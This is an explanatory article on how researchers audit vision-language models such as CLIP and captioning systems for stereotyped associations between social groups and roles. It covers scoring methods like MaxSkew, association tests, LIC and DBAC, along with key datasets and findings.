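# Auditing stereotyped visual associations in vision-language models

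## What is a stereotyped visual association, and how is one audited?

Vision-language models are machine-learning models trained on images and text together. They match pictures with words, describe pictures, or produce pictures from a written prompt. A stereotyped visual association is a link that such a model makes between a social group and a trait, role or object when nothing in the picture or prompt supports it. An audit is a structured test for these links.

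In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had a version of CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, label photographs of people with one of 42 occupations. The model labelled 78.2% of the 179 female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the 180 male doctors. It labelled only 13.4% of the women and 37.2% of the men correctly. Since it is poor at recognising doctors of either sex, the gap of almost 39 points between women and men mislabelled as nurses matters more than either error rate alone. The model also labelled 20.1% of the male nurses as doctors, but only 3.1% of the female nurses.

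### The kinds of model

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn an input into a vector, a long list of numbers, called its embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and the text that accompanied them. For each batch of N image-text pairs, training pushed the embeddings of the N true pairs together and those of the N² − N false pairings apart. This rewards the use of any regularity that helps tell true pairs from false ones. If web pages that mention nurses mostly show women, the link between the word "nurse" and a person's apparent sex is one such regularity. Many later models share the two-encoder design, and all models with this design are called "CLIP-style models".

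A captioning model writes a sentence about a picture. A visual assistant is a language model with an image encoder attached, and it describes pictures and answers questions about them. It produces its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by probability, and a stereotype can enter through these choices. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) gives the example of a model that infers "doctor" because the person shown is male. Image generators produce pictures from prompts, so a stereotype appears in whom they depict and how.

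An auditor can easily count labels but has to interpret sentences. For generated pictures, a person or a classifier has to judge the apparent gender and race of each face before the auditor can count the results.

### How a CLIP-style model assigns a label

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues used it for zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into classes without any training examples for the task. The user writes each class into a sentence such as "A photo of a doctor", and the text encoder embeds every sentence. The image encoder embeds the picture. The program then computes the cosine between the picture and each sentence, multiplies it by a scale factor s, and converts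 the results into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(label) = exp(s × cosine for that label) / sum of exp(s × cosine) over all labels

A toy example with invented numbers shows how a stereotype can enter a model's embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but these have only two, the first for medical clothing and equipment and the second for female appearance. The text "doctor" has the embedding (1, 0) and "nurse" has (0.8, 0.6), so "nurse" leans towards female appearance. A photograph of a man in a white coat has the embedding (1, 0), and a photograph of a woman in the same coat has (0.8, 0.6).

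| Photograph | Cosine with "doctor" | Cosine with "nurse" | Probability of "nurse" (s = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in white coat | 1.0 | 0.8 | 12% |
| Woman in white coat | 0.8 | 1.0 | 88% |

The label has flipped even though the coat is the same. In practice, a smaller difference between the two cosines can produce the same 88%. Radford and colleagues let the scale factor rise as high as 100, where a difference of 0.02 is enough.

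The probabilities always add up to 100% across the labels offered, so the model has to assign the picture one of them even when none fits. Radford and colleagues warn that the results of their bias tests can change with the list of classes and how each is worded.

### Four findings that go by the name of bias

Some findings of "bias" show only that a model can recognise gender or race. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP classified gender with over 95% accuracy in every race category of one large set of faces. This shows that the embedding contains information about gender, but not that the information affects which occupation the model assigns. Recognition can still do harm. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* that systems which sort people by appearance deny them the chance to identify themselves and reinforce the belief that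 gender is visible. Recognition can also rest on a stereotype, as in the systems they cite that tag female snowboarders as men.

Unequal performance across groups is different from a stereotyped association. Auditors often measure it by recall, the share of people in a class whom the model labels correctly. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) found that a smaller CLIP model's recall was 21.7 points higher for dancers who looked female than for those who looked male, and 16.4 points higher for gardeners who looked male than for those who looked female. According to *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), CLIP classifies both male and female legal secretaries accurately, but is much more accurate for male lawyers than for female ones. Such gaps often match stereotypes, but they can have other causes, such as blurred or badly lit pictures of one group.

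An audit is more informative if it records which wrong labels a model assigns. In *Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023), CLIP models mislabelled Black doctors in computer-generated pictures as physician assistants 34% more often than white doctors. Most of the mislabelled pictures looked much like the correctly labelled ones, so poor image quality is an unlikely explanation.

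Skewed representation arises when the prompt or search mentions no group. If someone asks an image generator for "a doctor" twenty times and gets nineteen men, the problem is the proportion of men, not any single picture. Judging that proportion requires a reference point, such as equal shares or the actual workforce. MaxSkew, a common score for image search, compares each group's share of the results with a desired share. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of work on image generators, therefore treats a measured skew as a description and refers to fairness only when researchers also state a norm or a threshold.

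The choice of norm matters, because norms conflict. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models*, set out the standard ones. Write Ŷ = 1 when the model applies a label, Y = 1 when the label is true, and Z for the person's group. Demographic parity requires the model to apply the label equally often in both groups:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)

Equality of opportunity requires this only among people for whom the label is true:

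Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = 1)

If a larger share of the women than of the men in a test set are nurses, a perfect classifier satisfies equality of opportunity but violates demographic parity.

A stereotyped association in the strict sense requires the model to attach a role or trait to a group without evidence. The survey of image generators lists clothing, posture and signs of economic status as things a model may add unprompted. This can happen even when every label is accurate, as it may be in the tagging systems Katzman and colleagues point to, which tend to give men tags about their professions and women tags about their looks. The most direct test keeps the evidence the same and changes only the group, for instance by using similarly composed photographs of male and female chief executives.

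By this standard, the doctor result is strong but not conclusive. It shows both a performance gap (13.4% correct against 37.2%) and errors in the stereotyped direction. But the men and women were different people in different photographs, so the visual evidence was not held fixed.

### Perceived gender, perceived race and the test sets

All these tests need a group label for each person, but nobody can tell from a photograph how someone identifies. Lee and colleagues note that annotators' biases are unavoidable unless the people pictured supply the labels themselves. Most test sets therefore label perceived gender or race, as judged from appearance by an annotator or a classifier. This is a smaller problem for these tests than it might be elsewhere, because the model also has only appearance to go on, so perceived gender is roughly what a stereotyped association would respond to. But the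 results describe how a model treats people who look a certain way to annotators, and are little evidence of how it treats people whose identity differs from what annotators perceive.

Three datasets recur in this research. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) contains faces with a balanced racial mix. CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), contains pictures of celebrities. The doctor photographs come from FACET, by Gustafson and colleagues at Meta.

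| | FairFace | CelebA | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr | About 200,000 images of 10,000 celebrities | 32,000 images showing 50,000 people |
| Group labels | Seven race groups, two genders, age groups | "Male" and "Young"; no race | Perceived gender presentation, skin tone, age group |
| Other labels | None | 38 attributes, such as "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup" | 52 occupations and activities; hair, headwear, lighting and more |
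| Annotators | Crowd workers | A professional labelling company | Trained reviewers in six countries |

FairFace labels faces by race, while FACET records skin tone instead. Kärkkäinen and Joo, who built FairFace, hold that annotators can judge race from a face and that skin colour is a poor substitute because it does not separate, for example, East Asian from white faces. They left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they had too few pictures. They also discarded faces when two rounds of three workers could not agree on them, which skews the dataset towards people who fit the categories neatly. Gustafson and colleagues left race out of FACET, partly because misclassification can cause distress. They used a ten-point skin tone scale and warned against treating skin tone as a proxy for race. A finding about race on FairFace is therefore not interchangeable with one about skin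 tone on FACET.

A more basic problem with CelebA is that people often disagree about its labels. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) had people label the pictures again, and only 12 attributes reached 95% agreement between annotators. Even for those 12, the error rate in the original labels varied greatly and seemed high for training data. "Attractive" is also a matter of opinion, so a model trained on that label may reproduce the labellers' taste.

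FACET suits tests about occupations best, but annotators perceived 67% of the people in it as male and 21% as female. They placed only 95 people outside the two categories. The part of FACET that Yasser and colleagues used has 55 such people, with fewer than 20 in any occupation, so their statistical tests compare only men and women. Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that a person in scrubs could be a doctor or a nurse, and let annotators record a second class in such cases. This ambiguity probably accounts for some of the male and female doctors whom CLIP labelled as nurses. It would explain the gap between the sexes only if the pictures of female doctors were more ambiguous than those of male doctors.

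### Black-box and internal audits

A black-box audit varies a model's inputs and measures only its outputs. The auditor only needs permission to query the model, so the method works on commercial systems whose makers keep secret how they work. Comparing embeddings from a CLIP-style model also counts as a black-box test, because the final embedding is an output.

An internal audit reads or changes the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) or its weights (the numbers fixed by training). Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call full access of this kind white-box access. They also describe a compromise in which an outside auditor runs analyses on the developer's servers but cannot copy the model. They use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for access to training data and documentation. Much internal work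 concerns CLIP-style models, partly because OpenAI released CLIP's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access, which black-box audits rely on, should be the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about how the particular system behaves. Black-box audits also make no assumptions about how the system works inside, but they find only what the chosen inputs can bring out. Katzman and colleagues make a similar point about tests for objectionable tags, because somebody has to list the tags beforehand and a complete list is probably impossible.

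If an auditor could identify the concepts a network uses internally, an internal audit might reveal associations that nobody had thought to test. It might also show where in the network an association sits, which output tests cannot do. Knowing the location might then allow a narrow correction that leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Casper and colleagues make all three claims for white-box tools in general, though much of their evidence comes from other kinds of failure, such as inputs designed to fool a model.

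Lee and colleagues report that many studies have found that bias in a model's embeddings does not always carry over into the tasks people use the model for. Some information about gender may also be necessary for good performance. Casper and colleagues give an example from language models: if no classifier could recover a user's politics from a model's internal representations, that would be strong evidence that the model does not pander to users' politics. This argument doesn't work for CLIP and gender, because CLIP's embedding clearly contains information about gender. To show that gender influences the label "nurse", an internal audit has to change the relevant activations and measure the effect on the output.

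## What have audits of CLIP-style models found?

Most audits of CLIP-style models are black-box tests with one of three designs. In a labelling test, the auditor adds charged labels such as "criminal" to a list of neutral ones and counts how often the model assigns them to photographs of each group. In a retrieval test, the auditor searches a set of photographs with a query that mentions no group, such as "a photo of an ambitious person", and counts how many people from each group appear in the results. An association test compares how similar two groups' embeddings are, on average, to those of pleasant and unpleasant words or pictures.

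### Charged labels in the first audits

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, Radford and colleagues had it sort 10,000 FairFace photographs into 21 classes. Fourteen classes each paired one of FairFace's seven race groups with one of its two genders. The other seven were "thief", "criminal", "suspicious person", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan", and a photograph of a face could not justify any of them.

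CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the photographs. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The rates also differed sharply by race:

| FairFace race group | Given a crime-related label | Given a non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
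| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave the non-human labels most often to Black faces, in line with an old racist slur. It gave the crime labels more often to white and Indian faces than to Black faces, contrary to the familiar stereotype. The test's design may explain part of this, because CLIP had to choose one class per face and so was more likely to choose a non-human or crime label when the correct race label fit poorly. In a separate test, CLIP's accuracy at recognising race was 58.3% for white faces and 91.3% for all other groups combined.

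The results by age show how much CLIP's choice of label depends on which other labels are available. With the original classes, CLIP gave 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 a crime-related or non-human label. When the researchers added the class "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. For people in their twenties, it fell only from 16.3% to 15.0%. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reported the same experiment.

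The labels a system displays also depend on its probability threshold. Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, using a list of 300 occupations as labels. When they kept only labels with a probability of at least 4%, the top labels for both sexes were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A product that shows only the most probable labels would hide these associations without removing them from the model.

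### Scores for search results

Retrieval tests avoid the forced choice between labels, but they need a way to turn the mix of people in the results into a number. The most common score is MaxSkew. The auditor takes the k pictures most similar to the query, divides each group's share of them by the share it ought to have, and takes the natural logarithm. The largest value over all groups is the score:

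MaxSkew@k = maximum over groups of ln(share in the top k / desired share)

If 80 of the top 100 pictures show men, 20 show women, and the desired share of each is 50%, the skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for women. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.47. A MaxSkew of 0 means no group is over-represented.

MaxSkew depends only on the most over-represented group. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence sums share × ln(share / desired share) over all the groups, which gives 0.19 in this example. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the results are spread across the groups. It is the sum of −share × ln(share), divided by the logarithm of the number of groups. It ranges from 0 (one group only) to 1 (equal shares), and is 0.72 here. Entropy has no term for a desired share, so an auditor who uses it as a fairness score is treating equal shares as the ideal.

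MaxSkew leaves that choice open, and the choice can reverse the finding. The same 80 men and 20 women give these scores:

| Desired share of men | Value for men | Value for women | MaxSkew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.47, men over-represented |
| 70% | 0.13 | −0.41 | 0.13, men over-represented |
| 90% | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.69, women over-represented |

MaxSkew also depends on the cutoff k. If the first 10 results are all men but the first 1,000 include 550 men, then MaxSkew against equal shares is 0.69 at the first cutoff and 0.10 at the second. Audits use different cutoffs. *From Global to Local* (2025), which compares 29 CLIP models, uses the top 1,000 FairFace pictures, while the audit in the next part uses the top 100. The maximum possible score also rises with the number of groups. With equal desired shares, it is ln 2 = 0.69 for two genders but ln 7 = 1.95 for seven race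 groups, so a higher score for race than for gender does not by itself show a stronger bias.

The photographs have to suit the norm too. If 70% of the people in a collection are men, even a random selection will look skewed against a target of 50%. This is one reason so many audits use FairFace, which has a balanced mix of groups.

### So-B-IT

Early audits used short lists of words that researchers already suspected of revealing bias. In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a much longer list, called So-B-IT (Social Bias Implications Taxonomy), with 374 words in ten categories: appearance, behaviour, education and wealth, crime, health, occupation, portrayal in the media, politics, religion and general stereotypes. They took words from earlier studies and asked the language model GPT-3.5 for more, keeping about 40% of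 its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list has a Western focus.

They put each word into a caption, such as "a photo of a/an [adjective] person", and retrieved the 100 FairFace pictures closest to it. They then computed the normalised entropy of the results by gender and by race, and averaged it over the words in each category. The audit covered four models:

- OpenAI's original CLIP.
- OpenCLIP, an open-source counterpart whose developers trained it on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion web images with captions.
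- FaceCLIP, whose training data consisted of pictures of faces.
- DebiasCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers had adjusted to reduce gender bias.

Gender bias was by far the strongest for occupation words, while race bias was strongest for words about religion, politics and education. Part of the race result comes from measuring bias against equal shares for each race group. For example, OpenCLIP tied "Buddhist" most closely to East Asian faces, but religions are not spread evenly across the seven race groups. A face is still no basis for inferring religion, but this skew differs from one for "terrorist" or "ambitious".

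OpenCLIP had the least race bias of the four models and the most gender bias. Hamidieh and colleagues examined it more closely by measuring, in standard deviations, how much more similar a caption was to one group's faces than to everyone else's. The highest-scoring crime word was "terrorist" for Middle Eastern faces (1.05), "felon" for Black faces (0.37) and "psychopath" for white faces (0.32). The size of the score is more informative than the word itself, because almost all the words in the category are ugly. The link between Middle Eastern faces and "terrorist" is about three times as strong as the other two. Among words for behaviour, "ambitious" scored highest for men and "bossy" for women.

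Some associations appeared only when the researchers looked at race and gender together. More than half of the pictures retrieved for "homemaker" showed Indian women, who would make up about 7% if all 14 combinations of race and gender had equal shares. For "CEO" the model mostly retrieved white men. An audit of gender alone would have found that the model associated "homemaker" with women, but it would have missed the racial patterns.

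DebiasCLIP had the least gender bias of the four models, as its developers intended, but the most race bias. Compared with the original CLIP, it associated white people more strongly with "ambitious" and "rich", and Middle Eastern men more strongly with "terrorist". Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that reducing one bias can increase another. However, some of the difference in race bias could come from the image encoder, because DebiasCLIP uses ViT-B/16 while the original CLIP in the audit uses ViT-B/32, which divides pictures into coarser patches. Comparing models with the same encoder before and after debiasing would isolate the effect of the debiasing.

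The researchers also looked for the occupation stereotypes in training captions. In LAION-400M, a smaller dataset related to OpenCLIP's training set, 69% of the captions containing "nurse" and a gendered pronoun had a female pronoun. That fits the model's behaviour but does not show that the captions caused it.

### Association tests

The Implicit Association Test is a psychological experiment that times people as they sort words or pictures into pairs of categories. If someone is faster when "flower" shares a category with "pleasant" than when "insect" does, psychologists take this as a sign of an association. Embeddings have no reaction times, so the version for models uses similarity instead. For a picture or word w, the auditor computes

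s(w) = average cosine with the pleasant items − average cosine with the unpleasant items

and then compares groups X and Y:

d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / standard deviation of s over both groups

A positive d means that the model links X with pleasantness more than it does Y. Because d is a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, it can be large even when the cosines barely differ. If s averages 0.02 in one group and 0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.01, then d is 1, which researchers usually regard as a large effect. With CLIP's scale factor at its maximum of 100, a shift of 0.01 in the difference between two labels' cosines multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. That can change the predicted label only when the two probabilities are already close.

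In *Multi-Modal Bias*, Janghorbani and de Melo (2023) extended this kind of test beyond gender and race. Their dataset, MMBias, has 3,500 pictures from Flickr, 250 for each of 14 groups defined by religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation. They searched for each group with 10 to 12 keywords, and human annotators removed irrelevant pictures.

Among the charged words tested, "impoverished" and "terrorist" were closest to the pictures for Islam in CLIP's embedding space, while "saint", "saintly" and "blessing" were among the closest for Christianity. "Extremist" and "hardliner" were closest for Judaism, and "peace" was closest for Buddhism. The closest words included "love", "loved" and "cherished" for heterosexuality, and "offending", "vulgar" and "perverse" for homosexuality.

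The pictures of different groups did not show matching scenes, so these results are weaker evidence than a test that changes only the group. A Flickr search for a religion can return shrines, crowds or protests, and CLIP responds to all of these. Some of the words are also ambiguous. "Hateful" and "prejudice" appeared on the list for homosexuality too, and web pages may use those words to describe how others treat gay people. This does not explain "perverse", or the link between Islam and "terrorist".

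Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models. About 79% of the 3,406 results pointed in the same direction as known human associations. To check how much the test materials mattered, they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant items from earlier studies with words and pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. The share of results with an effect of at least 0.2 rose only from 67.9% to 70.2%, so the overall finding does not depend on one set of items.

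These totals need to be interpreted carefully because several tests concern flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons. Ghate and colleagues report that better-performing models often show more bias, but the strongest correlations they highlight are for these harmless pairs (0.56 for flowers and insects, 0.78 for instruments and weapons). A good model should probably learn that people like flowers more than insects. In the gender tests, better models tended to shift towards associating men with pleasantness, whereas people usually associate it more with women. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that associations are widespread than that more accurate models are more prejudiced.

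### Larger models and larger datasets

Ghate and colleagues studied 131 models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted bias best, while architecture made little difference. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to show more bias. An earlier comparison of nine CLIP models, which Ghate and colleagues cite, had linked larger training sets to less gender bias.

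Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, tried to separate the effects of model size, dataset size and data source. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on 400 million or two billion LAION pairs, each with a small or a large image encoder. They tested every model on FairFace, which shows only faces, and on PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in 24 kinds of scene.

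Their main score is also called "Max Skew", but it is not the logarithmic score described above. It is the gap between two groups' rates divided by the lower rate. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminal, the score is 0.5. For race, they average the score over all pairs of groups. The scores for crime labels were:

| Model and training pairs | Encoder | Gender, FairFace | Gender, PATA | Race, FairFace | Race, PATA |
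|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 400 million | Small | 1.19 | 1.09 | 1.81 | 3.59 |
| CLIP, 400 million | Large | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | Small | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million | Large | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | Small | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion | Large | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

In CLIP, the larger encoder had far less gender skew than the smaller one. It also had much less race skew on PATA images, but much more on FairFace images. In OpenCLIP, the larger encoder had more gender skew in three of four comparisons and more race skew in all four. Training OpenCLIP on the larger dataset raised gender skew in three of four comparisons and race skew in three of four.

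The paper's abstract is less reliable than these figures. It states that switching from OpenAI's data to LAION improves gender fairness and worsens race skew, but the large encoder's scores on FairFace show the opposite on both counts. Because the scores are based on ratios, small differences can also produce high scores when a label is rare. Rates of 3% and 1% give a score of 2, while rates of 30% and 20% give 0.5. The large OpenCLIP models gave crime labels to 3% of FairFace portraits, against 13% for the large CLIP model, so their high gender scores reflect an uneven distribution of a rarer error. Crime labels were also less common than negative adjectives about warmth and friendliness, which the small CLIP model matched to 62% of the portraits.

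Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of dataset size more cleanly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025). They trained models of the SigLIP family, Google's variant of CLIP, on one, ten or 100 billion image-text pairs. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, with smaller datasets repeated, so the amount of training stayed the same. The researchers then had the models label random pictures from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, as "Male" or "Female". The models chose "Male" between 83% and 88% of the time, and neither more data nor a larger model consistently reduced this preference. Increasing the dataset from ten to 100 billion pairs also didn't weaken the links between gender and occupation when the models chose labels such as "secretary" or "manager" for FairFace portraits.

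Deliberate changes to the data had a much larger effect. *SigLIP 2* (2025) used training data that its developers had adjusted to balance the number of men and women and to weaken links between gender and occupation. On the same kind of test with random pictures, the distance from an even split fell from 35.5 percentage points in the original SigLIP to 7.3 in a SigLIP 2 model of the same size. Larger models tended to have less of this bias. These are the developers' own results, and they cover only a general preference for one gender. The paper gives no score for occupations, although the developers had adjusted the data for those too.

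Independent evidence on SigLIP 2 is less favourable. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, audited it and three other multilingual models in ten languages. They found bias in all four, contrary to the idea that training on many languages reduces it.

Larger models are not reliably more robust in general either. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) studied 194 models using the rank correlation between size and performance, where 1 means that larger models always do better. The correlation was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a CelebA test with one misleading cue, and only 0.05 on a test with several misleading cues at once. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of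 group and class where it does worst. Worst-group accuracy measures unequal performance, so the study is only indirect evidence about stereotypes.

In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (October 2026), Azizi, Razmara and colleagues audited SteerViT systems, which add new layers to existing image encoders of this kind so that a text prompt can direct them to part of a picture. They showed these systems grids of four computer-generated people who were identical except for perceived race, and moved each person through all four positions. This design meets the strict standard for a stereotyped association because only the group changes.

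In the version built on SigLIP 2, the prompt "the man" selected the Black woman in a grid of four women 46.8% of the time, where chance is 25%. Crime words selected the Black person 4.3 percentage points more often than occupation words did. On grids of real faces with two men and two women, "the person" selected a woman only 31.2% of the time. The version built on DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, was more biased on all three measures, at 75.6%, 9.2 points and 15.4%. Azizi and colleagues traced the DINOv2 version's biases to the added layers, so the SigLIP 2 figures are probably weak evidence about SigLIP 2 itself. They do show that a system can be biased even when the developers of its encoder took care to balance the training data.

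## What have audits of captioning models and visual assistants found?

Unlike CLIP-style models, captioning models and visual assistants write text, so auditors have to decide which words count as evidence of a stereotype. The first audits simply checked whether a caption got the person's gender right.

### Captions that take gender from the scene

In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested Show and Tell, an early captioning model, on photographs from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday scenes with five human captions each. They counted a picture as showing a woman if at least one human caption used "woman" and none used "man", and the reverse for men. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by about three to one.

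| Picture shows | Right gender | Wrong gender | Neutral word, such as "person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman | 46.3% | 34.1% | 19.6% |
| A man | 75.1% | 4.2% | 20.7% |

When the model used a gendered word for a woman, it was wrong about 42% of the time, compared with about 5% for a man.

The surrounding objects seem to explain many of these errors. Among captions that mentioned a motorcycle and a person, 40% of those written by humans used a male word for the person, compared with 81% of the model's. Burns and colleagues also blanked out one small square of each picture at a time and measured how much the probability of the word "man" or "woman" fell. The square that caused the largest drop lay on the person only 42.8% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a square chosen at random. Showing the model equal numbers of men and women during training reduced the error rate for women only from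 34.1% to 33.8%. The researchers suggest that particular pairings, such as women with umbrellas, stayed unbalanced.

### Skin tone and choice of words

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had crowd workers label the perceived gender and skin tone of 28,315 people in COCO photographs. Annotators could not reliably assign a single gender to about a third of the 5,413 pictures that previous researchers had labeled by gender from the captions, for instance because the person was too small. Some of the errors previously attributed to Show and Tell may therefore be disagreements with a human guess, though this would not explain why errors were so much more common for women.

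The workers labelled 61.0% of the people as lighter-skinned and 8.1% as darker-skinned. Zhao and colleagues then compared the captions that six models wrote for the two groups. On a measure of how closely a caption's wording matches human captions, four models scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher for lighter-skinned people, with overall scores above 90. A measure of whether the caption mentions the right objects and attributes showed no clear difference, so the models apparently recognised the content about equally well for both groups.

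To test word choice separately, the researchers matched each picture of a darker-skinned person with the most similar picture of a lighter-skinned person, masking out the people before comparing the pictures. They kept the closest 40% of pairs, a total of 876 pictures. They then trained a classifier to predict the person's skin tone from which of 100 common words appeared in the caption, leaving out racial terms. The score was the probability that the classifier would rank a random caption from one group above a random caption from the other, so 50% is chance. The classifier scored 61.8% on human captions and between 62.8% and 68.0% on the models' captions.

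Zhao and colleagues conclude that newer models differ more in how they describe the two groups, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The three newer models scored 64.4%, 66.0% and 68.0%, while one older model scored 65.9%, with a margin of error of about four points. One notable difference was the use of "road" versus "street", which is harmless. More troublingly, one newer model used racial or cultural descriptors in 14 captions, and in ten of these cases no human caption had used any.

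### Measuring bias amplification in captions

Bias amplification occurs when a model's outputs link a group to a trait more strongly than its training data does. Counting how often words occur together is a poor way to measure this in captions, because it treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as different activities and misses the "not" in "not cooking".

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, trained classifiers to detect the link instead. Their score is called LIC, for Leakage for Image Captioning, and takes four steps:

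1. Replace gender words in both human and generated captions with a marker, so that "a woman in a white dress" becomes "a [gender] in a white dress".
2. Replace words in the human captions that the model never uses with another marker. People have a richer vocabulary, which could otherwise hide amplification.
3. Train one classifier to guess the person's gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the generated captions, using equal numbers of men and women.
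4. For each test caption, record the classifier's confidence if its guess is right and zero if it is wrong. Then average the results.

LIC = average for generated captions − average for human captions

A classifier with no information about gender would be right half the time with 50% confidence, for an average score of 25 on a scale of 0 to 100. Human captions scored 38 to 40, and captions from nine models scored 43 to 51. LIC ranged from 3.7 to 11.8, so all nine models amplified gender bias by this measure. But most of the excess over 25 was already present in the human captions.

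Oscar, the most accurate of the nine models, used the wrong gender in only 1.4% of captions, yet its LIC was 9.2. So a model can get a person's gender right and still describe men and women in more stereotyped ways than people do. For skin tone, LIC ranged from 4.5 to 8.6.

The claim that every model amplifies gender bias depends partly on the classifier. When Hirota and colleagues used a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model, and fine-tuned it on the captions, Show and Tell's LIC score fell from 3.7 to −0.8 and another older model's fell from 5.1 to 0.3. The other seven models still had clearly positive scores.

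Hirota and colleagues also tried to find out where the bias came from. Hiding the person in the picture lowered the average for Oscar's captions from 48.5 to 39.7, and also hiding the object most strongly linked to gender lowered it only to 39.0. They attribute much of what remained to the part of the model that produces language. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier still guessed the hidden person's gender better than chance. The language part could strengthen a gender cue, but the cue itself must have come from the rest of the picture, such as a kitchen or a baseball field.

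### Which way the link runs

A model that writes "a woman with a knife" too often may be inferring a woman from the knife, or a knife from the woman. These errors call for different corrections, but LIC cannot separate them. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) proposed a directional score, DBAC (Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*.

To measure the effect of gender on objects, they also train a classifier to guess gender from captions without gender words. They treat its accuracy, Q, as an estimate of the probability of the gender given the caption. Bayes' theorem then converts this into the probability of the object given the gender, on the assumption that the object is the only relevant part of the caption:

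P(object | gender) ≈ Q × P(object) / P(gender)

They calculate this value for the model's captions (M) and the human captions (H):

DBAC = (M − H) / (M + H)

Positive scores mean amplification and negative scores mean reduction. To measure the effect of objects on gender, the method masks the object words and trains the classifier to guess the object.

Nair and colleagues checked the object-to-gender score by covering more and more of the people in the photographs, which forced BLIP, a captioning model, to rely on the surroundings. The score rose steadily from 10 to 33 (multiplied by 100), as it should. LIC fell from 11.3 to 0.1, with no steady trend in between.

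These are the results for 13 models, also multiplied by 100:

| Model | Gender to object | Object to gender |
|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell | −44 | 27 |
| Show and Tell with Equalizer | −9 | 26 |
| Transformer | −37 | 12 |
| UpDown | −42 | 12 |
| Oscar | −40 | 11 |
| BLIP | −34 | 10 |
| SAT | −30 | 8 |
| FC | −39 | 6 |
| ViT-GPT2 | −39 | −2 |
| Att2in | −40 | −6 |
| BakLLaVA | −63 | −3 |
| LLaVA | −76 | −7 |
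| Florence | −58 | −10 |

Eight models amplified the tendency to infer gender from objects, which fits the motorcycle result from 2018. The last three are newer models not trained on COCO's captions, so their scores measure how their captions differ from COCO's, not whether the models amplify the bias in their own training data.

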